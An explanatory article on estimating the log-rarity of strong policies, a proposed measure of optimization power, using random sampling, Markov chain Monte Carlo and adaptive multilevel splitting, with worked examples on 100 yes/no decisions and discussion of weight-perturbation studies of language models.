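# Estimating the rarity of strong policies by multilevel splitting and annealing

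## What log-rarity measures and why random sampling cannot reach it

Log-rarity measures how hard it would be to match a policy by chance. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, such as a complete plan of replies for one side in chess or the set of weights in a neural network that controls a robot. If one in eight randomly generated policies does at least as well as the policy under study, that policy's log-rarity is 3 bits, because 8 is 2 to the power 3. If only one in a million does as well, the log-rarity is about 20 bits.

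Log-rarity is one proposed measure of optimization power, the ability of a designer, a learning algorithm or natural selection to reach results that chance almost never produces. It has a one-line definition but is hard to estimate. The obvious method is to generate random policies and count the good ones, but good policies are so rare that the count stays at zero for longer than anyone can wait. Estimating log-rarity is therefore a problem in rare-event simulation, a branch of statistics used earlier in engineering reliability and molecular dynamics.

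### From scores to bits

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the usual score for ranking policies is the expected return, which is the total reward a policy collects in one run of the task, averaged over any randomness in the task. The regret of a policy is the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own, so a perfect policy has zero regret. A policy is strong if its score reaches a stated threshold, which can be expressed as a minimum score or an equivalent maximum regret.

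The word "random" needs pinning down too. The reference distribution is the probability distribution that supplies the random policies: a fair coin for every decision, say, or a bell curve for every weight of a network. Once the reference distribution and a threshold s are in place, the definition is

log-rarity(s) = −log₂ P(score ≥ s),

where P(score ≥ s) is the probability that a single draw from the reference distribution is a strong policy. For the log-rarity of one particular policy, s is that policy's own score. The volume of a set of policies means the probability that the reference distribution gives to the set, so log-rarity is also minus the logarithm of the volume of the strong policies.

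Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed this formula for outcomes in a blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of outcomes from worse to better and a measure of how much of the outcome space a given set takes up, which for a finite space can be a simple count. If p is the fraction of the space that ranks at least as high as the outcome that happened, the optimization power is log₂(1/p) bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so p is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits.

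Yudkowsky interpreted the number as how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed that no optimizer was at work. Yudkowsky's post also applies the measure to plans, where it describes how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. This is the same quantity as log-rarity, with policies as the plans and expected return as the utility. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody will compute exact values for most real problems, and offered the measure as a gold standard, as exact Bayesian updating is for practical inference.

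Ten years later a member of the AI Alignment Forum, levin (2018), in *A universal score for optimizers*, turned the idea into an explicit score for agents. The aim was to give meaning to claims such as "AlphaZero is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess", which compare players of different games. If A is a finite set of available actions, u(a) the utility of action a, â the action that the agent took, and n(·) the number of elements in a set, then the C-score is

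C(u, â) = −log [ n(a : u(a) ≥ u(â)) / n(A) ].

For chess, levin treated each "action" as a whole policy, a mapping from positions to moves, and defined utility as the probability of winning against a known distribution of opponents. In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that actions must be policies whenever the environment involves chance, because a fixed list of moves cannot respond to what happens. With base-2 logarithms and a uniform reference distribution over policies, a policy's C-score is its log-rarity.

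### What a bit is worth

Each additional bit of log-rarity halves the fraction of random policies that do at least as well. As levin noted, moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% therefore adds the same amount as moving from the top 10% to the top 1%, about 3.3 bits. A policy with L bits of log-rarity takes an average of 2^L random draws to match. The post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) quotes the example of a solution that would take a million random tries to equal, which has 19.9 bits.

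Random sampling reaches only low log-rarities. If ties are rare, a random policy has an average log-rarity of 1.44 bits, whatever the task. The best of k random policies averages roughly log₂ k bits, plus slightly less than one more, so a search through a million random policies reaches about 21 bits and a search through a trillion about 41. A learning algorithm that reaches several hundred bits has found a policy that random sampling could not have found.

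The formula uses scores only to rank the policies, so doubling or cubing every score leaves a policy's log-rarity unchanged. The rewards inside a task cannot be transformed as freely when the task involves chance, because changing the relative size of two rewards can reorder the policies by expected return. levin made the same qualification that only the ordering of utilities matters in deterministic games, but their sizes also matter once there is randomness.

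Some critics object that a measure based on rank ignores how much better one policy is than another. Log-rarity also depends heavily on the reference distribution. For example, *Neural Thickets* (2026) reported that on some tasks, most small Gaussian perturbations of a pretrained network's weights improved accuracy. With those perturbations as the reference distribution, beating the pretrained network on those tasks has a log-rarity of less than one bit.

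### One hundred yes/no decisions

A toy problem with a known answer illustrates the difficulty. A policy consists of 100 independent yes/no decisions, each with one correct choice, and its score is the number of correct decisions. The reference distribution sets each decision by a fair coin toss. A strong policy gets at least 90 decisions correct, which is equivalent to a regret of at most 10.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A strong policy makes at most 10 wrong decisions out of 100, so the number of strong policies is the number of ways to choose at most 10 decisions from 100, which is 19,415,908,147,836. This is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of all policies, so the log-rarity is 55.9 bits. Almost nine in ten strong policies make exactly 90 correct decisions, the minimum for a strong policy. This concentration at the threshold is typical when volume falls quickly as the threshold rises.

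Extrapolating from the scores of random policies can badly misjudge how rare strong policies are. Random scores here cluster around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and a histogram of a few thousand of them looks like a bell curve. That curve gives a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a score of 90 or higher (counting from 89.5, the usual correction for whole-number scores). This is about ninety times too large, so it understates the log-rarity by 6.5 bits, even though the bell curve fits the bulk of the scores very well. In a real task, where the score might jump once a policy learns some essential trick, the scores of ordinary policies may give no indication of how rare the strong ones are.

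### Counting successes

The direct method, naive Monte Carlo, draws N policies independently from the reference distribution, scores them all, and reports the fraction that are strong. It works well on easy tasks. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) applied it to standard control problems. They drew 10,000 small networks per architecture, with every weight from a standard normal distribution, ran each network for 20 episodes without training, and recorded its average score. On CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, over 3% of the random networks without hidden layers solved the task. That is a log-rarity of about 5 bits, so random guessing can be expected to find a solution within about 33 tries. Oller and colleagues concluded that the benchmark is trivial. They define a task's difficulty as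 the probability mass of the acceptable weights, which is the volume of strong policies without the logarithm.

How good is such an estimate? Write p for the true probability that a draw is strong. The fraction of successes is an unbiased estimate of p, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals p. Its typical error follows from the variance. A single draw counts as 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has variance p(1−p), and averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value, and Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, give it as

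relative error = √((1−p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

The product Np is the number of successes to expect, so the number of successes sets the accuracy, however many failures come with them. Ten per cent accuracy takes about 100 successes. The CartPole experiment produced some 300, enough for a relative error of about 6%. For a target relative error ε, the number of draws is (1−p)/(ε²p), and it grows in inverse proportion to p. Applied to the 100 decisions, the formula gives the following:

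| Correct decisions required | Fraction of random policies | Log-rarity in bits | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 85 |
| 60 | 0.028 | 5.1 | 3,400 |
| 70 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 14.6 | 2.5 million |
| 80 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 30.7 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 90 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 55.9 | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 100 | 1.3 × 10³² |

A threshold of 60 is about as hard as CartPole. At 70 the method still runs comfortably on a laptop, and at 80 it needs a powerful computer. At 90, a computer that scored a billion policies per second would need about 207 years. Real policies take far longer to score, since each one has to be run through its task, often many times.

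An error of 10% in p shifts the log-rarity by only 0.14 bits, and for most purposes an answer within a bit or so would do. Tolerating a relative error of 100% cuts the number of draws by a factor of about a hundred. The threshold of 90 then needs 6.5 × 10¹⁶ draws, or two years on the same imaginary computer. Raising the threshold by another ten points would increase the number of draws by many times that factor.

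The random-sampling estimate is unbiased because its errors cancel exactly on average, but no single run comes close to the true probability here. With a million draws and the threshold at 90, the chance of even one success is about 1 in 65 billion, so the experiment almost always returns an estimate of zero. If a strong policy does turn up, the estimate is one in a million, which is 65 billion times too large. Taking logarithms adds a further bias, because minus the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too high on average, and it is infinite when the estimate is zero.

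### When no draw succeeds

Even if N random draws produce no success, they still give an upper confidence bound on p, the probability that a single draw succeeds. All N draws fail with probability (1−p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/N when N is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after N draws with no success, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to doctors who read reports of operations with no complications, as a reminder that zero observed cases do not mean zero risk.

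After N failed draws, the rule of three gives a lower bound on log-rarity of log₂(N/3) bits. This bound is about 18 bits after a million failed draws and about 38 after a trillion, since doubling the number of draws raises it by only one bit. The failures give no upper bound, because they would also occur if strong policies did not exist.

In the experiments of Oller and colleagues, the best of 10,000 random networks fell short of the solved score on Acrobot, Pendulum and MountainCar, three other classic control tasks, for every architecture they tried. The 3/N rule then puts the log-rarity of a solution above 11.7 bits for each architecture, but the counts are consistent with either 13 bits or 1,300. levin came to the same conclusion about the C-score. Random sampling yields lower bounds, and levin calls the naive method a "no-go" for any good chess player because the sample will never contain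 an equally good policy. levin suggested biasing the sampling towards good policies and then correcting for the bias, which requires an optimizer at least as good as the one under study.

### Sampling by small steps

An alternative to independent draws is to sample with a Markov chain, a random walk in which the next step depends only on the present position. Markov chain Monte Carlo runs such a walk, with steps that leave a chosen distribution unchanged, for long enough that its position is in effect a draw from that distribution. The standard method is the Metropolis algorithm, which *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (Pal and Mesikepp, 2025) describes for walks on a finite set. Each step proposes a small random change, and each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse. If the chosen distribution gives the new position at least as much probability as the old one, the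 walk moves there. Otherwise it moves there with probability equal to the new position's probability divided by the old one's, and stays put the rest of the time.

In the running example, a small change means flipping one randomly chosen decision. Suppose we want to sample uniformly from the policies with at least 90 correct decisions. These policies all have the same probability and the rest have none, so the Metropolis rule reduces to making the flip if the score stays at 90 or above and otherwise keeping the current policy.

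At first, the walk's position depends on where it started. Mixing is the gradual loss of this dependence. Pal and Mesikepp define the mixing time as the smallest number of steps after which the distribution of the walk's position is within a chosen distance of the target distribution, from the worst possible start. The 2¹⁰⁰ policies of the example are the corners of a 100-dimensional cube, and a walk that flips decisions with no threshold mixes in a number of steps that grows like n log n, where n is the number of decisions. For n = 100, that is only a few hundred steps in a space of about 10³⁰ policies.

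The mixing time depends more on how the policies are connected than on how many there are. If the same number of policies lay along a ring, with each step leading only to one of two neighbours, the mixing time would grow with the square of the number of policies, and the walk would need more than 10⁵⁸ steps. Strong policies in a real task may lie in either kind of space, or in one where the walk mixes even more slowly, and we usually have no theorem to determine which.

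Even perfect mixing is not enough to estimate the log-rarity. A walk confined to strong policies produces typical strong policies, but it needs a strong policy to start from and can't be used to work out what fraction of all policies are strong. A walk over all policies visits the strong ones in the right proportion, but in the example that is one step in 6.5 × 10¹⁶, which is no better than independent draws.

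Multilevel splitting avoids this problem by writing the tiny probability as a product of moderate ones: the share of all policies that clear a low threshold, times the share of those that also clear a slightly higher one, and so on up to 90. If each factor is one half, 56 of them multiply to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Ordinary sampling can estimate each factor as long as one can draw from the policies that cleared the previous threshold. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to language models, and *Hash-augmented adaptive multilevel splitting Monte Carlo algorithm for accurate estimation* (2026) applies it to very small p-values in statistics.

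## Which policies count as random

Every method for estimating log-rarity, including splitting, draws policies from a reference distribution, and the choice of that distribution can change the answer far more than any sampling error. If policies are drawn by flipping a fair coin for each of the 100 yes/no decisions, getting at least 90 right has a log-rarity of 55.9 bits. If they come from a source that gets each decision right with probability 0.9, 58% of them are strong and the log-rarity falls to 0.8 bits.

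| Chance that a random decision is right | Fraction of random policies with at least 90 right | Log-rarity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 55.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 35.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 19.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.0057 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.8 |

Log-rarity therefore depends on both the policy and the reference distribution. Changing the distribution never reverses the ranking of two policies, because any sampled policy that scores at least as high as the better one also scores at least as high as the worse one. But it does change the difference in their log-rarity. Scores of 80 and 90 are 25 bits apart under fair coins and less than one bit apart under the 0.9 source.

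### Coins, weights and programs

The simplest choice is to make every deterministic policy equally likely, as Levin did for chess. Conveniently, decisions in situations that never arise don't affect the fraction of policies that are strong, because they multiply the numbers of strong and weak policies by the same factor. The drawback is that a uniformly random policy has no regularity. In chess, its moves in two nearly identical positions are unrelated, so policies that apply one sensible rule across many positions are extremely rare.

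Oller and colleagues used random network weights for their control tasks, which gives a different distribution over the same behaviour. Many settings of the weights produce the same policy, and some policies take up far more of the weight space than others. In an extreme case, a network has a single weight and answers yes to everything if the weight is positive and no to everything otherwise. If yes is correct in all 100 decisions, half of all random draws are perfect, and the log-rarity of a perfect score is 1 bit instead of 100. If yes is correct in only half of the decisions, no weight reaches a score of 90, and the log-rarity of that score is infinite. Real architectures also tie decisions together, though less drastically, so a log-rarity measured over weights depends on the architecture and on the spread of the initial weights.

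A third option favours policies that short programs can compute. Each ℓ-bit program has weight 2^−ℓ, and a policy's probability is the total weight of the programs that compute it. The length of the shortest such program is the policy's Kolmogorov complexity.

Favouring simple policies in the reference distribution removes most of the bits of log-rarity when the task has a pattern, and adds few when it has none. As a rough illustration, suppose each draw from the distribution starts with a coin toss. On heads, the policy gives the same answer 100 times, yes or no with equal chances. On tails, it tosses a fair coin for each decision. If the correct answers are all yes, a quarter of the draws are perfect and the log-rarity of 90 correct is 2 bits. If the correct answers are an irregular mixture of yes and no, only the tails draws can produce a strong policy, and the log-rarity is 56.9 bits,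 one more than with fair coins alone.

*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) uses program length to assess how hard an environment is. The method takes a population of policies written in a small language for agents, estimates each policy's complexity by compressing its program, and examines the joint distribution of complexity and total reward. An environment is easy if many simple policies do well in it. The method measures the policies' complexity rather than the environment's because some very complicated environments give high rewards to very simple behaviour. The paper tests the method on a set of elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a fixed local rule, with agents placed among the cells.

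Program length also depends on the programming language. By the invariance theorem, which Hernández-Orallo cites in favour of the approach, switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two, and the same bound applies to log-rarity. If a translator takes 500 bits, log-rarity can differ by about 500 bits between the two languages, which matters little for a log-rarity of a million bits but makes a log-rarity of 50 bits meaningless. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so in practice any such distribution is an approximation.

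Vanessa Kosoy's alignment protocol, outlined in *PreDCA*, illustrates a problem with drawing random policies uniformly. The protocol is meant to infer what an agent wants from its policy. It rates a candidate utility function U in proportion to 2^−K(U) divided by the probability that a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent did, where K(U) is the complexity of U. In logarithms, the rating is log-rarity minus complexity. A commenter asked which distribution the random policies come from and pointed out that a uniform one gives high ratings to absurd candidates, such as a utility function that assigns 1 to acting exactly like this particular brain and 0 to anything else.

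Suppose an agent's answers to the 100 decisions follow from a 30-bit program, and 90 of them are right. The absurd utility function "1 for exactly this list, 0 otherwise" has a complexity of about 30 bits. Under fair coins, it gives the agent a log-rarity of 100 bits, for a rating of about 70. The function "number of correct decisions" gives a log-rarity of only 55.9 bits, so its rating is lower however simple it is. Under a program-length distribution, the agent's policy has a probability of at least about 2⁻³⁰, which caps its log-rarity at about 30 bits by any utility function and reduces the exact-list function's rating to about zero. A simple utility function can still rate well above zero if every policy that does as well by it is complicated. Commenters on *PreDCA* proposed a simplicity prior of this kind as the solution.

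### Description length and KL divergence

That cap is a reason to distinguish log-rarity from description length. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify one particular policy, whereas log-rarity takes into account every policy that is at least as good. Under fair coins, every list of 100 answers takes 100 bits to specify, but a list that scores 50 has a log-rarity of only 0.9 bits. Under a program-length distribution, a long, clumsy program has a large description length but a low log-rarity if a short program does just as well.

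Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a closer relative. It measures how far a distribution Q has moved from a starting distribution P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(π) log₂ [Q(π)/P(π)],

where the sum runs over all policies π. A post by OpenAI on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimize for it, uses KL divergence as the amount of optimization that a procedure has done. The post notes a case in which the two measures coincide. Draw from P until a sample lands in some chosen subset, and keep that sample. The resulting KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability under P.

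Conditioning P on the set of strong policies, which has total probability p, gives a distribution Q. This removes the weak policies and divides the probability of each strong one by p. The ratio Q(π)/P(π) is then 1/p for every policy that Q can produce, so the average of its logarithm is log₂(1/p), which is the log-rarity.

For any other Q that produces only strong policies, the divergence is larger:

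KL(Q‖P) = log-rarity + KL(Q‖P conditioned on the strong set).

The second term measures preferences among strong policies, which the threshold does not require. A source that always outputs one fixed list with 90 correct answers has a KL divergence of 100 bits from fair coins. Of these, 55.9 are the log-rarity, and the other 44.1 come from choosing one list among the 19 trillion strong ones. So log-rarity is the smallest KL divergence possible for a source that always outputs a strong policy.

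A source that doesn't have to reach the threshold every time can be closer to fair coins. For an average score of 90, the minimum distance is 53.1 bits, which is achieved by getting each decision right with probability 0.9. This source misses the threshold 42% of the time.

The two measures also differ for the best of n random samples. According to OpenAI, the KL divergence is then log n − (n−1)/n in natural logarithms. For a million samples this is 18.5 bits, while the winner's log-rarity averages 20.8. In OpenAI's experiments on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats (14.4 bits) before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. OpenAI also notes that at small divergences, best-of-n produces more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning does. A trained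 model can move far from its starting distribution in ways that don't improve its score, and log-rarity doesn't count that movement.

### Random changes around pretrained weights

For a large language model, it is usually more natural to start from pretrained weights than from random ones. In *Neural Thickets*, Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola centred the reference distribution on a pretrained model and added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight. They define solution density as the probability that the perturbed model beats the original model's score by at least a margin m. At m = 0, the negative logarithm of this density is the log-rarity of the original model's score.

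The experiments used open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and tested 500 perturbations of each. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems, the share of perturbed models that matched or beat the original rose from 0% at the smallest size to 64% at the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%, so the log-rarity fell from 3.6 bits to 0.7. On GSM8K, the log-rarity is 0.6 bits for the largest model. For the smallest, the rule of three puts it above 7.4 bits if none of the 500 perturbations succeeded.

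The bits do not compare models on a common scale, because the threshold is each model's own score, which rises as the models improve. Ties also count as successes, so a model whose score was unaffected by the noise would have a density of 100%. Robustness to noise could therefore explain part of the trend, though not all of it, since Gan and Isola found that the density of improvements of at least five percentage points also grew with model size.

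They called the dense regime a thicket and exploited it with a method named RandOpt, which perturbs the weights thousands of times, keeps the 50 versions that do best on a small set of training examples, and has them vote on each answer. With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some of the gain came only from better formatting. On GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model, RandOpt reached 86.7% accuracy, with 19.0 points coming from answers that the original model had right but in the wrong format and 12.3 from problems that it had got wrong.

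The same procedure gave results near zero at every size when applied to networks without pretraining. Gan and Isola reproduced the contrast in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Small perturbations of untrained weights hardly changed the predictions. After pretraining on several types of curve, some of 1,000 perturbations continued a straight line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and perturbing it brought no benefit. A reference distribution centred on pretrained weights leaves out the improvement due to pretraining, so a log-rarity of 0.6 bits for a 32-billion-parameter model does not measure how rare such a model is among all settings of its weights.

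Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) disputed the explanation in an October reply, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They reproduced the gains, then removed the weight changes step by step. On Countdown, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% unmodified and 90.8% with RandOpt. Perturbing only one component of the model's first layer block recovered at least 85% of that gain. They then froze the whole model and added random numbers to its logits, the scores it gives each possible next token. Each ensemble member had its own random numbers, which stayed the same for every question. Selection and voting worked as before.

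On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for perturbed weights with the same number of samples. Across 28 combinations of model and task with a budget of 5,000 samples, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22, and each won three of the other six. Even ordinary random sampling with a majority vote and no selection reached 77.7% on MATH-500. Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting are enough to explain the gains, without assuming a neighbourhood full of experts.

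This is persuasive about RandOpt's accuracy, but it does not refute the measured densities, which count single perturbed networks with no vote. Dufour and colleagues also argue that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the logits in a nearly linear way. Their linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred token at a noise level of 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. The density measurements used 0.005. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that useful structure in weight space may exist, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters.

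Not every pretrained model has such neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, ran a similar search on 18 language models in November. They drew 300 perturbations at several noise levels, kept the 20 best on one set of examples, and checked whether those still improved on the original with fresh examples. On GSM8K the search found at least one such expert in 12 of the 18 models, and on average a fifth of the selected perturbations held up. (The fifth refers to preselected networks, so it does not convert into a log-rarity.)

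Their explanation is the width of the target. They had found that adding one constant vector per layer is usually enough to adapt a model to a task, and they measured width by how far they could stretch or rotate that vector before losing half the gain. Across nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or applying a letter cipher, random search found an expert in none of the quarter of cases with the narrowest regions and in 17% of the quarter with the widest. Within the eight models where the search found any expert, the correlation between width and density was 0.43, so width explains some of the variation in density but leaves much of it unexplained.

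### Objections to counting in bits

The dependence on a reference distribution is also the most serious objection to log-rarity as a measure of optimization. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. The commenter's example was a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. On this view, someone has to supply those probabilities before using the measure, even though the measure was supposed to provide them. Another commenter objected that an observer who knows exactly how an optimizer works will not be surprised when it succeeds, and so will measure no optimization. The reply was that Yudkowsky's baseline assumes no optimizer, so knowledge of the optimizer does not belong in it.

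Defining a random policy as one produced with no optimizer leaves the reference distribution unspecified. For neural networks, it could be a distribution over freshly initialized weights or one centred on pretrained weights, and the two would give very different results. It is therefore sensible to treat the choice of distribution as part of the question. Log-rarity measures what further training adds if the distribution is centred on pretrained weights, and also covers pretraining if the weights are freshly initialized.

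Bits also don't measure how much better one policy is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* imagines an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only a tiny bit better, and argues that such an AI is nothing to fear. In the 100 decisions, going from 50 correct to 60 takes 4.2 bits, while the same ten-point gain from 90 to 100 takes 44.1. Commenters defended this property because it reveals that the task leaves little room for improvement. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of 1, another hundred bits can't improve the result much. Both sides have a point, and reporting regret alongside log-rarity settles most of the dispute.

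Log-rarity also doesn't measure the computation needed to find or run a policy. One commenter compared two puzzles, finding the number that makes a sum come out right and finding values that make a logical formula true. The puzzles can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either, yet the first needs only subtraction and the second has no known efficient method. Exhaustive search would also get full marks if it had unlimited time. Defenders replied that the measure applies to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, and a search still running at the deadline has achieved nothing. This works for comparing systems, but not for judging a finished policy, whose log-rarity is the same whether it came from insight or a trillion guesses. A reference distribution can take into account the running time of the policy itself. The computer scientist Leonid Levin's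 Kt complexity, for example, adds the logarithm of running time to program length, so taking a million times as many steps adds about 20 bits. This still leaves out the computation used to find the policy.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also tries using the utilities themselves instead of the ranking. Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves an agent's choices unchanged, so neither should affect a good measure. One attempt measures each utility relative to the worst outcome and asks what fraction of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For example, if four equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best contributes half of the total, which gives 1 bit. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening reduces the best outcome's share to about a quarter and doubles the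 measure to about 2 bits, although nothing that can happen has changed.

Another approach, from John Wentworth, turns the utility function into a probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average number of bits needed to encode the outcome under that distribution. The equivalence is exact, but each bit is just a unit of utility, so doubling the utility function doubles the optimization power of every action.

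## Multilevel splitting through rising score thresholds

Multilevel splitting climbs towards the strong policies in stages, through a series of rising score thresholds s₁ < s₂ < … < s_m, called levels. The last level is the threshold that defines a strong policy. Any policy that reaches s₂ has also reached s₁, so

P(score ≥ s₂) = P(score ≥ s₁) × P(score ≥ s₂ | score ≥ s₁),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The second factor is the share of the policies at or above s₁ that also reach s₂. Applying the same step to s₃, and so on up to the last level, gives

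P(score ≥ s_m) = P(score ≥ s₁) × P(score ≥ s₂ | score ≥ s₁) × … × P(score ≥ s_m | score ≥ s_{m−1}).

Logarithms turn the product of the stages' survival rates into a sum, so the log-rarity of the last level is the total of the bits from each stage. A stage that one policy in ten survives adds 3.3 bits, and estimating that survival rate from 1,000 independent samples gives a relative error of about 10%.

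To estimate the last factor, we need policies from the reference distribution that reach s_{m−1}, and these are almost as rare as the strong policies. Splitting obtains them by copying policies that have already reached that threshold.

### From particle physics to earthquakes

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris proposed splitting in 1951 to calculate particle transmission. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) also credits Marshall and Arianna Rosenbluth, who studied the shapes of polymer molecules in the 1950s.

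*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Dean and Dupuis, 2007) analyses the classic version, in which the rare event is that a randomly moving particle enters a target region before it enters another region. When a particle first crosses a level, the program replaces it with several copies, which share its weight and then move independently. The program deletes any particle that enters the other region. The estimate is the total weight that reaches the target, and it is unbiased if and only if the copies' combined weight equals the original's on average. If the levels are poorly chosen, the number of particles can grow exponentially, or so few can reach the target that most runs return zero.

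A policy does not change by itself, so splitting needs a way to move from one policy to another. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck provided one in 2001 with subset simulation, which keeps the number of particles constant and moves them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. They wanted to know how likely tall buildings and bridges were to fail in an earthquake, as Zuev (2015) recounts in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*. In that problem, the random input is the ground motion, and the score is a structural response such as roof displacement. To apply the method to policies, we replace the ground motion with a policy and the structural response with the policy's expected return.

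### The algorithm

Subset simulation carries N policies at the same time, which are its particles. With levels chosen in advance, it works like this:

1. Draw N policies from the reference distribution and score them.
2. Record the fraction that reach the next level and discard the others.
3. Copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N particles again.
4. Move each particle by Markov chain Monte Carlo inside the level. Propose small random changes, apply the Metropolis rule for the reference distribution, and reject any change that takes the score below the level.
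5. Go back to step 2 with the next level. After the last level, multiply the recorded fractions.

Step 3 works because the policies from the reference distribution that reach s₁ are a correct sample of all policies above s₁. The Markov chain therefore starts in the right distribution and needs no warm-up, as Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011) point out in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*. The chain's purpose is to make the copies differ from one another. Immediately after step 3, 1,000 particles may contain only 100 different policies, and they are worth no more than 100 samples until the chain has moved the copies to different policies.

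Cérou and Guyader observe that the loop is also a genetic algorithm, with selection in step 2 and mutation in step 4. Levin's objection that sampling biased towards good policies would require an optimizer at least as good as the one under study therefore applies to splitting too. Splitting is itself an optimizer, and it produces a positive estimate only if some of its particles reach the threshold.

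### Choosing the levels during the run

Evenly spaced levels would fail badly on the 100 yes/no decisions. A level of 60 keeps 2.8% of random policies. Only 0.14% of those reach 70, 0.0014% of the policies at 70 reach 80, and 0.0000027% of the policies at 80 reach 90. A run with 1,000 particles would almost certainly lose all of them before reaching 80.

For a fixed number of levels, the variance is smallest when every stage keeps the same share of the particles. Nobody knows in advance which scores achieve this, so subset simulation usually finds them as it runs. The user picks a share p₀, such as 0.1. At each stage, the program sorts the particles by score and sets the next level where the top tenth begins. This continues until more than a tenth of the particles already reach the final threshold. The estimate is p₀ raised to the number of completed levels, times the fraction of particles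 in the last stage that reach the final threshold.

With N = 1,000 and p₀ = 0.1, the first level for the 100 decisions is about 57 correct, the second about 62 and the third about 66. The gaps keep shrinking until, near the top, each new level is about one point above the last, because only 12% of the policies with at least 89 correct decisions have 90 or more. After 16 levels, we expect about 153 of the 1,000 particles to have at least 90 correct, which gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁶ × 0.153 = 1.53 × 10⁻¹⁷, or 55.9 bits.

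Whole-number scores cause a problem because hundreds of particles share the same score, so no level separates exactly the best tenth. Cérou and Guyader break ties by attaching an independent random number to each particle. For the 100 decisions, we can add a random number between 0 and 1 to the score, treat it as part of the policy, and redraw it during the moves. This makes the score continuous without changing the probability of reaching 90, because a policy reaches 90 with the added number exactly when it reaches 90 without it.

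Cérou and Guyader prove that, for large N, setting the levels from the particles does not reduce accuracy, even though it makes the levels random. Under mild conditions on the score and the moves, the adaptive method has the same variance as a method with fixed levels in the best possible places. The only extra work is sorting, which adds a factor of about log N to the running time.

### Replacing only the worst particle

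Taken to its limit, the adaptive method discards a single particle at each step. It finds the worst of the N particles, makes that particle's score the new level, and replaces it with a policy that scores higher. In practice, the replacement is a copy of one of the other particles after a series of moves. Each step keeps a share 1 − 1/N of the particles, so if it takes J steps for every particle to reach the threshold, the estimate is

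estimated probability = (1 − 1/N)^J.

Bréhier and colleagues work out how J behaves in an idealized case, where every replacement is a fresh, independent draw from the reference distribution above the current level. They first change the scale. Instead of its score, give each policy its log-rarity in natural units, −ln P(score ≥ its own score). If the score is continuous, the value for a random policy follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the task. (This is the average of 1.44 bits for a random policy, since one natural unit is 1.44 bits.)

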